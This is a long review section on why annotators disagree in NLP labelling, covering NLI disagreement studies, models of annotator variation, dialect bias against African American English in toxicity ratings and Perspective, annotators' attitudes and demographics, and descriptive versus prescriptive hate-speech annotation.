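Jiang and de Marneffe identified ten possible causes of disagreement about inference and used them to label 450 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. A pair could have several causes. Of the 508 assigned, 68% concerned the meaning of the sentences, such as how to interpret "many". Another 20% concerned gaps in the guidelines. In one premise, Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal Prime Minister, and in the hypothesis her husband did. This is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same term of office, but neutral if the two men could have served at different times, and the guidelines did not specify which to assume. The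 remaining 12% were habits of the annotators, such as overlooking a small addition. In one case, nearly all annotators accepted a hypothesis that added "said the report" to a fact in the premise, although the premise mentioned no report.

None of the ten causes is a difference in values. But this was the judgment of two people with linguistic training, who had to guess what the annotators were thinking.

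### Asking annotators for their reasons

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked the annotators themselves. They recruited 48 native English speakers to relabel 122 MNLI pairs and explain every label they chose, with at least ten explanations per pair. In one premise, most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. According to the hypothesis, this stance has given Stephanopoulos "a very large pundit following". The answers came to 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction:

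- Entailment: "most pundits" can be taken to mean a very large following.
- Neutral: "most" could mean two pundits out of three, or they might follow Stephanopoulos for some other reason.
- Contradiction: nobody gains a large following overnight from one issue, so it must have come from something earlier.

Some of these people judged whether the following is large, and others judged what caused it. Jiang and colleagues found this kind of difference in focus in 28 of the 122 pairs. Only six responses, on three pairs, showed that someone had misread the sentences. The true number may be higher, because a short or vague explanation can hide a misreading.

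The explanations also showed that, in 16 cases, annotators chose the same label for different reasons. In one case, the speaker is sick of winter and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Some annotators chose contradiction because winter is not summer, while others chose it because a person who hates winter probably loves summer. One of the researchers sorted the annotators' explanations using a revised version of the earlier list of causes, and the result agreed poorly with the linguists' original guesses (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30).

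### Asking them to check their own labels

A person can give a reason for a bad label, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators judge the reasons in a second round. Four annotators (three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers) first labelled 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, each judged all 1,933 combinations of label and reason, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reasons for it.

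In one pair, the premise says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted their reasons in the second round. Another chose contradiction because the text "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected this reason, even though two of the other three annotators accepted it. The definition therefore identifies labels that annotators retract, which are not quite the same as labels that are wrong.

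By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels across the 500 pairs (about 15%) were errors. Removing them reduced the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted raised alpha to 0.69. Part of this increase is automatic, because deleting labels that people reject usually deletes disagreements. Even so, many pairs kept more than one label.

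Rare labels were often not errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI crowdworkers had chosen them, and 35 of the 100 rarest were errors, compared with about 15 expected in a random 100. When they instead ranked the labels by the other annotators' judgments of the reasons given for them, 47 of the top 100 were errors.

### Separating personal readings from noise

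Repeating a task can also distinguish a settled reading from a slip. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, built a statistical framework around this idea, which they took from survey research and psychological testing. In their model, the answer that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t depends on four things:

answer = f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

- μ_j + δ_ij is what the annotator believes the right answer to be: μ_j is the reading people share, and δ_ij is this person's stable departure from it.
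- β_j is how difficult or ambiguous the item is for everyone.
- ρ_i is the annotator's general tendency, such as being strict or careless.
- σ_ijt is noise from the occasion, such as tiredness.

Suppose two people each judge twice whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. If one says yes both times and the other says no both times, the difference is in δ. If one person says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, the difference is probably in σ. With only one answer from each person, the researcher cannot separate δ from σ. Under the older assumption of a single true label, δ is zero and every departure from μ counts as measurement error.

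Chew and colleagues applied the framework to the VariErr data. When they treated the consensus label as the truth, the odds of error were about nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on others. When they instead used each annotator's own later verdict, the odds were about two-thirds as high on ambiguous pairs as on others. Annotators thus departed from the consensus more often on ambiguous pairs but were less likely to reject their own answers later, as one would expect if they read the pairs differently. However, the measure of ambiguity came from the annotation patterns, so the first result is partly circular.

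Chew and colleagues concluded that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single shared one, but the results of their own test are more mixed. They estimated how much of the variation in second-round verdicts came from each source. A task with individual truths should show large effects for the person who gave the label and for particular pairings of labeller and judge. The variances were 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairings, against 0.94 for items and 1.16 for judges. The largest effect was therefore that some judges accepted more than others, which may reflect how strict they were rather than how they read the sentences. With only four annotators, none of these estimates is very secure, and the researchers describe their results as evidence for human label variation, not proof.

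In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for stable personal patterns among the same four people. They trained a program to identify which of them had written a label and its explanation. It was right 56.5% of the time for single answers, against 25% by chance, and 96% of the time when it averaged 50 answers by the same person. Some of this stability comes from writing style, as features such as sentence length and the use of "might" or "I" were enough to identify the annotator about half the time.

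With more workers, researchers can also look for groups who answer alike. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared how often pairs of workers agreed on two tasks in *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*. When workers judged whether two product descriptions referred to the same item, no groups stood out. When they judged whether a picture contained a "fashion related item", they fell into three groups. Independent mistakes would not produce such groups. Different tastes could, but so could an ambiguity in the question, if workers had different ideas of what "fashion related" covers.

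### Different readings without different values

Writers can also leave the link between sentences unstated. In one passage from a novel, a man lowers a window, and in the next sentence heavy rain is now falling. One worker read the link as "even though it was raining", and another thought the two things simply happened at the same time. The first worker had focused on the beginning of the sentence about rain, while the other had considered all of it.

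Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*. In their data, ten crowdworkers per item chose a connecting phrase from a list, and each phrase stood for one of up to 29 relations. At this level of detail, the ten workers chose an average of 6.3 different relations per item. To find out why, Yung and colleagues examined 300 labels that three workers had given to the same 100 items. In 35% of cases, the worker had agreed with at least one of the others. The rest divided as follows:

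| Cause of the differing label | Share of all 300 labels |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the text | 31% |
| Difficulty (complex sentences or missed clues) | 15% |
| Error | 11% |
| Task design, such as a phrase that sounded wrong in context | 8% |

People's beliefs and identity affect how they label toxic language, but researchers have not linked demographics to how people read discourse relations. Yung and colleagues take this from earlier work and did not test it, so a link may still be found. However, someone's politics seem unlikely to affect whether they think rain fell "while" or "even though" a man opened a window. The workers differed in which part of the text they focused on, which clues they noticed and which relations they generally preferred. Labels can therefore vary from person to person without depending on anyone's values.

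Some of these personal patterns mostly reflect uncertainty rather than a particular reading of the text. Two workers chose "no direct relation" unusually often, which looks like a consistent preference in the data, but Yung and colleagues found that they tended to fall back on it when a passage was hard.

### How much is careless work or vague instructions?

Better workers and clearer instructions would probably not remove most of this disagreement. Carelessness is common, given how many workers failed the ChaosNLI checks, but pairs remained split after the screening. The trained VariErr annotators also made mistakes, but they took back only about one label in seven. In the discourse study, errors made up 11 of the 65 percentage points of disagreement. That figure could be too low, because the researchers counted a label as an error only if they could find no justification for it, and a determined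 reader can find a justification for many labels.

The objection about instructions is stronger. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept theirs light and told workers to use their best judgment, so their 20% partly reflects what those instructions left open. They recount an old dispute over this choice. In 2005, Zaenen and colleagues wanted the task defined precisely, including how much world knowledge annotators could use. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained people, because language programs need to draw the inferences people actually draw.

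A strict definition of entailment, requiring the hypothesis to be true in every possible situation where the premise is, would settle some cases. The woman with headphones might be listening to a podcast, so the label would be neutral. A rule about whether two sentences refer to the same term of office would settle the Mughal pair. Neither rule would settle whether a stadium with room for forty thousand holds "many" people.

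More context did not reduce disagreement between annotators in an experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related one. Workers saw only the two words, the two sentences, or the second sentence with a whole paragraph as the premise. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could account for the wider spread. But the evidence for separate peaks in the ratings also grew between words and sentences, and it did not weaken when workers saw the full paragraph.

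## Toxicity ratings and the people who give them

People's values affect how they rate toxic language (hateful, abusive or offensive text) more than how they interpret what a sentence implies. Websites use programs trained on such ratings to find comments that moderators may want to remove. If raters mark a harmless way of speaking as offensive, these programs can end up silencing people who speak that way.

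### False flags on a dialect

Perspective, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. The second sentence is in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans. To AAE speakers, it is an ordinary way of saying the first. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, where they looked for the source of the disparity in crowdworkers' labels.

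They took two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in AAE. The estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. These correlations alone don't prove that the workers were biased. Collection of the smaller dataset started from a list of 1,000 hate speech terms, so its AAE tweets may not have been typical.

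Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on each dataset and counted its false flags. Among tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in English more typical of white Americans. For the second classifier, which labelled tweets as abusive, the false-flag rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this gap, because the first classifier matched the workers' labels more often on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on the others (87.5%). The false-flag rates were calculated as if the workers' labels were correct. When workers and the classifier both labelled a harmless AAE tweet offensive, it was not counted as a false flag, so the real share of harmless tweets flagged was probably higher.

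The researchers also ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. It rated about 20% of the tweets by Black authors as offensive, and 13.5% of those by white authors. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of gap between dialects in classifiers trained on five datasets.

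One remedy is to train the classifier to discount signs of AAE, as Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) did in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Their classifier wrongly flagged far less AAE text as toxic and lost little accuracy.

Sap and colleagues instead changed what the workers knew. They asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The researchers asked a third group to consider the author's likely race directly. For the AAE tweets, the shares of "yes" answers were:

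| What workers had in front of them | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information lowered ratings of whether a text could offend anyone. Only the information about race had a statistically significant effect on whether raters said the text offended them personally.

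Some workers may have mistaken a dialect for rudeness and corrected themselves once they knew what they were reading. In that case, the extra flags were ordinary mistakes. But the workers, about three-quarters of whom were white, may also have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues suggest.

### Fifteen posts and 641 raters

The dialect experiment showed that the same tweet gets different labels when workers know more about it. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how labels differ with the person giving them. They chose five posts of each of three kinds, and made sure that no post belonged to more than one kind:

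- Anti-Black posts express racial prejudice without swearing. One author says of avoiding Black doctors that "it's just my preference".
- AAE posts contain neither prejudice nor swearing. One advises that there "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off".
- Vulgar posts contain swear words that are not aimed at any group, as in a complaint about mosquito bites that "fucking hurt".

Mechanical Turk workers tended to be white and liberal, so the researchers first ran a short survey and then invited only Black workers, white liberals and white conservatives. Of the 641 people who took part, 85% were white and 13% Black, while 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. Each participant rated how offensive and how racist all 15 posts were. The offensiveness score combined the answers to two questions, one about offence to the participant and one about offence to anyone.

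Participants then answered questions on seven scales. For each scale, the table gives an example of what it covers and the correlation between participants' scores and their average ratings of how racist the five anti-Black posts were.

| Scale | Example of what it covers | Correlation with racism ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the US | −0.574 |
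| Harm of hate speech | Offensive language harms minorities | 0.528 |
| Freedom of offensive speech | People should be free to say things that others find offensive | −0.467 |
| Altruism | Equality and social justice are important | 0.441 |
| Empathy | I imagine myself in someone's place before criticising them | 0.286 |
| Traditionalism | Customs and respect for elders are important | −0.237 |
| Language purism | There is such a thing as good, proper English | −0.167 |

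Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other. That share is 33% for racist beliefs and 19% for political conservatism, which had a correlation of −0.441. Race mattered much less. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. Given how few participants were Black, the difference in offensiveness is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or 1% of the variation. If both groups' ratings follow a bell curve, a Black participant would give a higher rating than a white participant in about 58% of randomly chosen pairs.

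The strongest correlation arises partly because the scale and the posts cover similar ground. One of the anti-Black posts plays down anti-Black racism as not a big deal, and someone who believes that discrimination has ended is likely to find that post reasonable. Scores on the scale also correlated closely with conservatism (0.703), so the study cannot separate the effect of politics from that of racial attitudes. Participants filled in the scales after rating the posts, which could have influenced their answers. The result is still useful to someone building a dataset, who needs to know which annotators will label a post differently, but it is weaker evidence about why they do.

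In a second study, Sap and colleagues imitated the way researchers usually build datasets. They took 571 posts from existing collections and had two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rate each one. The 173 participants answered one question per attitude instead of a full scale. People with higher scores for racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, and those who saw more harm in hate speech rated them as more racist. Political leaning was not significantly associated with ratings of these posts, and neither race nor gender was significantly associated with ratings of any kind of post. The second study used shorter scales and fewer people than the first, so it was less able to detect small effects.

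### Dialect and swearing

The link between political leaning and ratings reversed for vulgar posts. In the first study, conservatives found swearing somewhat more offensive than liberals did (a correlation of 0.171). People who scored higher for traditionalism (0.252) and language purism (0.106) also found it more offensive. None of the scales predicted how racist the vulgar posts seemed to raters.

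The associations were weaker for posts in African American English (AAE). In the first study, nothing predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts, and racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.089 with ratings of how racist the posts were. In the second study, where AAE posts could also contain swearing and slurs, conservatives rated them as more offensive and more racist. The association between conservatism and racism ratings was strongest for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

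Sap and colleagues suggest that some annotators rate ordinary posts in AAE as racist because they connect AAE with Black identity and consider any mention of race to be racist. This tendency can't be limited to conservatives. In the first study's comparison of the two harmless kinds of post, white participants and liberals rated AAE as significantly more racist than swearing, while Black participants and conservatives did not.

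Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how they rated AAE posts in either study, although the researchers had expected white annotators to be harsher. If these participants are representative, hiring more Black annotators would not necessarily have prevented the false flags found in 2019. The likely remedy is to hire people who know the dialect, or to tell annotators about the dialect.

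More conservative annotators tended to rate prejudice as less toxic and swearing as more toxic, so adjusting each annotator's ratings by a fixed amount, as Snow and colleagues did with emotion scores, can't correct for this bias. The adjustment would need to depend on both the annotator and the kind of post. A majority vote doesn't solve the problem either, since the result depends on who is in the majority.

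### Whose ratings Perspective matched

Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective's scores to check their language models' output and reduce harmful training data (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023). Perspective remains active until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

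Sap and colleagues ran Perspective on the 571 posts in October 2021 to find out whose judgments its scores resembled. They split the annotators at the average on each scale and correlated Perspective's scores with each group's ratings. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high for racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. On AAE posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of women, language purists and traditionalists than with those of men and people who scored lower on the two scales. The correlation was also slightly stronger for white annotators than for Black annotators, but that difference was not significant at the usual threshold.

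The correlations on anti-Black posts are weak evidence for Sap and colleagues' inference that Perspective seemed to underestimate the toxicity of these posts. The difference between 0.29 and 0.17 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Correlations also cannot show whether one set of scores is too low, which would require comparing the levels of the scores. A correlation could be low because people who reject racist beliefs rate nearly all anti-Black posts as very racist, which leaves little variation for any tool's scores to match.

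They also made 80 comparisons across every combination of trait, kind of post and type of rating. Twenty passed a loose threshold that about eight would pass by chance. So Perspective probably fit some people's ratings better than others', but any single difference could be due to chance. The researchers call this part of the work a pilot.

### Knowing the group and knowing the person

If a dataset records its annotators' age, gender, race and education, a program might learn to use these to predict how each person will label a new text. POPQUORN and DICES were built partly to study such questions. In POPQUORN, people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails, and in DICES, annotators judged whether conversations with a chatbot were safe.

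Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined these with ratings of sentiment and intimacy in tweets for *Beyond Demographics*. The combined data contains 147,297 annotations of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people, all in the United States. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the label that a particular annotator had given a particular text. Some versions received only the text, and others also received the annotator's four demographic attributes, an identifying number, or both. A number such as 72 doesn't describe the person, but it lets the model connect a new text with the labels that person gave to texts in the training data.

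When the model had seen the annotators in training but not the texts, demographics improved predictions slightly on all five tasks. The annotators' ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. When the annotators were also new, neither helped noticeably. The ID numbers could not help because the model had never seen them before, but demographics should still have helped if people with the same background labelled alike.

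To explain why demographics had helped with familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues compared common profiles with unique ones. Of the college graduates who rated offensiveness, seventeen were white women in their fifties and only one was a Black man in his sixties. Demographics improved the model's predictions most for people with unique profiles, and brought no consistent improvement for people with common ones. The model had apparently used unique profiles to identify individual annotators. The researchers also consider the possibility that people with rare profiles have had distinctive experiences that affect their ratings more strongly.

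Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They used six or more attributes at once, including political ideology, on one dataset of hate speech and one of toxic comments. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. Their best model scored 0.725 on hate speech, compared with 0.415 for a model given only the text and trained on majority labels.

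Most of that gap came from the choice of text encoder, the component that turns text into numbers. With RoBERTa, a different encoder, the text-only model scored 0.702 and theirs scored 0.710. On toxic comments with the same encoder, their model had a larger lead, scoring 0.645 against 0.613. Their split also kept texts, but not people, separate between the training and test sets. From the number of annotators they report, at least 2,262 of the 2,263 people in the hate speech test set must also have appeared in training. A detailed profile could therefore again have identified an individual annotator, and more attributes make more profiles unique.

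### Why averages are easier to predict

A program can be poor at predicting individuals and still good at predicting groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show why in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They count a judgment as 1 if the annotator finds a text offensive and 0 if not, and divide it into three parts:

judgment = baseline + group shift + individual residual

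The baseline is the share of people in general who find the text offensive. The group shift is how much higher or lower that share is among people with the annotator's demographic profile. The residual is the rest of the annotator's answer, and it averages to zero.

Suppose 40% of people in general find a post offensive, but 50% of one group do. The baseline is 0.4 and the group shift is 0.1. A member of the group has a residual of 0.5 if they find the post offensive (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1) and −0.5 if they don't. Either way, the residual is five times the size of the group shift.

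When a program predicts the average judgment of n people, its expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = squared error in predicting the expected average + σ²/n

Here σ² is the variance of the residual, which is 0.25 in this example. Nothing in the demographic profile can reduce the second part, but it shrinks as the number of people grows, provided their residuals are independent. The group shift stays the same size. A program that knows about the shift predicts 0.5, and one that doesn't predicts 0.4, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its error:

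| Group members averaged | Error without the group shift | Error with the group shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 |

Knowing the group reduces the error by 4% for one person, by half for 25 people and by 80% for 100.

Wang and colleagues used POPQUORN, DICES and D3CODE, whose annotators came from 21 countries, to measure how large the group shifts are in practice. They calculated how much of the variation between labels of the same item each demographic attribute could explain.

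| Dataset | Demographics recorded | Average labels per item | Most that any one attribute explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Region, country, age, gender, socio-economic status | 32.6 | 6.2% |
| DICES | Gender, race, age, education | 81.0 | 1.7% |
| POPQUORN | Gender, race, age, education | 8.7 | 2.6% |

Two people from the same group also agreed only slightly more often than two people from different groups. The largest gap was 3.1 percentage points, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

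Wang and colleagues then tested language models with and without this information. One version received only the post, a second also received the annotator's profile, and a third had to reason about how someone with that profile might read the post. In predicting individual labels, adding demographics barely changed accuracy for nine models that the researchers only prompted, and slightly lowered it for four that they trained. In predicting the population average, the squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128 for the prompted models that reasoned about profiles, and from 0.120 to 0.075 for the trained models. Predictions for separate groups also improved, but by less.

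The gain was largest for the whole population, which is surprising because the shifts of different groups should partly cancel out there. Part of the gain may come from how the researchers formed the averages. A trained model that receives only the post gives the same yes or no for every annotator, so its estimate of the share of the population that would say yes is always 0% or 100%. When the model also receives annotator profiles, its answers can vary, and their average can then fall between 0% and 100% even if the model has learned little about the groups. Assigning the profiles at random would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

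There is some evidence that the profiles did more than that. Wang and colleagues also had the models estimate what share of people would find each post offensive. The prompted and trained models that saw only the post put this share below 10% for 37.1% of items, but the actual share was that low for only 16.8%. With profiles and reasoning, the figure fell to 25.6%, so the models predicted near-unanimous agreement less often. The version with reasoning was also better at identifying which groups tended to give higher or lower ratings. A model correctly predicted that one Canadian annotator would object to a post about Canadians, but its reasoning also included the stereotype that women are more sensitive to some kinds of offence.

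### Choosing the annotators

These results are consistent with each other because the residual includes more than noise such as tiredness and wrong clicks. It also includes everything stable about a person that the profile leaves out, such as their views on free speech or racism. That is why the identifying number was so useful to Orlikowski and colleagues' model. It let the model use a person's past labels, which reveal habits and opinions that age and education mostly don't. The researchers point out that Aiqi Jiang and colleagues found something similar for sexist language in 2024, where attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics.

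The 33% for racist beliefs and the 6.2% for demographics are not directly comparable, because the first is based on each person's average rating of five posts and the second on single yes-or-no labels. Averaging removes some of the noise. A fairer comparison is within Sap and colleagues' first study, where attitudes clearly predicted more than race did.

A researcher who wants to know how a population would react still benefits from recruiting a demographically mixed group, since average differences between groups are real and can be larger for certain posts. But each group needs enough members. For the post that 50% of one group and 40% of another find offensive, a sample of two annotators from each group shows the first group as more offended only 39% of the time, while a sample of 100 from each does so about 91% of the time. Two Black annotators per post can contribute to an average over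 hundreds of posts, as in Sap and colleagues' second study, but two answers are too few to show what Black readers think of any one post.

Zhang and Çöltekin note that people may be especially sensitive to posts that attack their own group, but that crowdworkers usually receive posts at random and may see few of these. Their hate speech test set contained only 64 labels from non-binary annotators and more than 10,000 from men and women. They recommend giving all annotators a shared set of items that includes disputed cases.

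Sap and colleagues recommend also measuring annotators' attitudes, even if with only one question per attitude, and publishing the scores with the dataset. The scores would show users of the dataset whose judgments it contains but also expose the annotators, because a score for racist beliefs reveals much more about a person than a toxicity label does. Removing names may not protect them enough, since four ordinary attributes were enough to single out many of the people in Orlikowski and colleagues' data.

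Even with complete information about the annotators, a dataset maker would still have to decide whose judgments should count. Ratings from a representative sample of the public, including people who think racism is no longer a problem, can be used to estimate what the public finds racist. To estimate how much a post offends the people it attacks, the ratings have to come from a sample of those people. A website's operators might reasonably want either estimate, and the two can produce different gold labels for the same post. Some dataset makers have written detailed guidelines to narrow the range of answers, and some have chosen workers for their liberal views. According to Sap and colleagues, some of these datasets still show bias against African American English (AAE).

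## Hate speech labelled under three sets of instructions

Detailed guidelines can lead people who disagree about hate speech to give nearly the same labels. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. They assigned the workers at random to three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions:

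- The personal-feeling group said whether they personally felt the post was hateful, and tried to ignore what other people might think.
- The guidelines group said whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. They had detailed written guidelines and a request to disregard their own feelings.
- The definition group answered the same question about criteria, but had only a short definition. A post was hate speech if it was abusive and aimed at a protected group, such as women, or at someone for belonging to one.

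| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 0.68 |

The tweets came from the smaller of the two collections in which Sap and colleagues had found dialect bias. Röttger and colleagues chose only tweets on which the three original annotators had split two to one. The low scores therefore don't show how much people disagree about hate speech in general, but the comparison between the groups is fair because they all labelled the same tweets.

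### Why 74% agreement can mean so little

The agreement figure is the share of pairs of annotators who gave a post the same label, averaged over all posts. If a of N annotators call a post hateful and b do not, the share of matching pairs is:

[a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

If 17 of the 20 annotators call a post harmless and three call it hateful, the share of annotator pairs that agree is (17 × 16 + 3 × 2) / (20 × 19), or 73%. If all 200 posts received this split, average agreement would also be 73%, but the labels would not distinguish one post from another, and kappa would be slightly below zero.

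Röttger and colleagues did not report chance agreement, but rearranging the kappa formula recovers it:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For the personal-feeling group, this gives (0.739 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.67. People who labelled the tweets without reading them, but used each label as often as this group did, would have agreed 67% of the time. Reading the tweets raised agreement by only about 7 percentage points in this group, compared with about 22 points in the guidelines group, where chance agreement was 71%.

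Chance agreement is this high because one label was much more common than the other. An 80–20 split between the labels would give 68%.

Raw agreement can still mislead in recent work. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had people label test conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Three annotators were not unanimous on 23 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech and 301 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda argue that hate speech has tighter boundaries. But HarmBench has no hate speech category, so the annotators could probably answer "no" almost every time, which would produce high agreement under nearly any definition.

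### A short definition was not enough

Members of the definition group agreed with one another no more than members of the personal-feeling group did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues concluded that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views, even when they are asked about criteria.

An earlier German study had similar results. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked 56 people about 20 tweets on the refugee crisis. Twenty-five of them saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it. But people who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6%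 in the other group. Ross and colleagues concluded that raters needed more detailed instructions.

Röttger and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of such detail. According to their published prompts, only the guidelines group was told to disregard personal feelings, so it differed from the definition group in two ways. The guidelines probably mattered more than that one-sentence instruction, but a fourth group given the short definition and the same instruction would have tested this.

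### Surveying opinions or applying a policy

Röttger and colleagues call the personal-feeling task descriptive annotation because it records what annotators believe. They call the guidelines task prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief that someone else has written down. They argue that dataset makers should choose between the two based on what the data is for.

A descriptive dataset works like an opinion survey. Researchers can use it to find which posts people disagree about, model the views of different groups, or estimate how acceptable users would find a moderation decision. As with the toxicity ratings, the results depend on whose opinions the researchers collect.

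A social media company enforcing its own rules needs prescriptive data. If reviewers removed posts according to their feelings, whether a post stayed up might depend on who reviewed it. *CoPE* (2025), a paper about a language model that applies written content policies, reports that platforms write policies that leave as little as possible to personal judgment, and that they mostly don't allow frontline reviewers to use discretion. Labels made this way can train a program to apply the policy, and critics can read the guidelines and challenge them.

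Many datasets fall between the two approaches. Röttger and colleagues reviewed eleven English datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and judged that five followed one approach closely, four followed one moderately, and two followed neither clearly. In one of the last two, annotators worked from a list of eleven criteria, which included whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. If one annotator says yes and another says no, they may have different opinions about the hashtag, or one may have misunderstood the criterion.

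Röttger and colleagues say that such a dataset has no clear use, because it neither surveys opinions nor consistently applies a policy. This is a little strong, since researchers have used both datasets to train classifiers that reproduce most of the labels. But a developer who uses one of these classifiers can't say whose view of hate speech it applies.

### Subjectivity depends partly on the question

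Shmueli and colleagues give hate speech as an example of subjective labelling. That description fits the group asked for their personal feelings, but the group given guidelines was closer to objective labelling, because the label the researchers wanted did not depend on the annotator's opinion. The topic and the posts were the same, so whether labelling is subjective must depend partly on the question annotators are asked.

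Asking annotators to apply a rule instead of reporting facts can change their answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Some annotators only reported whether an item had certain features, such as a meal being high in sugar. The researchers counted an item as breaking the rule if the annotator reported any forbidden feature. Other annotators saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it.

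The researchers had 2,000 items per rule, with 20 annotators for each item under each question. Annotators who were asked only about features produced more violations for all four rules. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. A platform that asks workers for facts and has a computer apply its rules would therefore flag more posts than people applying the same rules themselves. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the questions about features "descriptive", but they mean questions of fact, not requests for personal opinions.)

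The topic still matters, because some topics need far more guidance than others. Most people can mark the nouns in a sentence with few instructions, but a one-sentence definition of hate speech did not improve agreement. A topic that sounds factual can also be difficult. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.50 when annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, but an average of only 0.25 across languages when they judged whether tweets were scams. Kappa falls when one label is rare, so the two figures may not fairly show which question is harder.

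### High agreement does not make the guidelines right

The guidelines group's high agreement is good evidence that they applied the guidelines, since the other groups agreed so much less, but not that the guidelines define hate speech well. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement. A rule that every post containing a slur is hateful would be easy to follow, so annotators would agree almost perfectly, but they would mislabel posts by speakers who have reclaimed the word.

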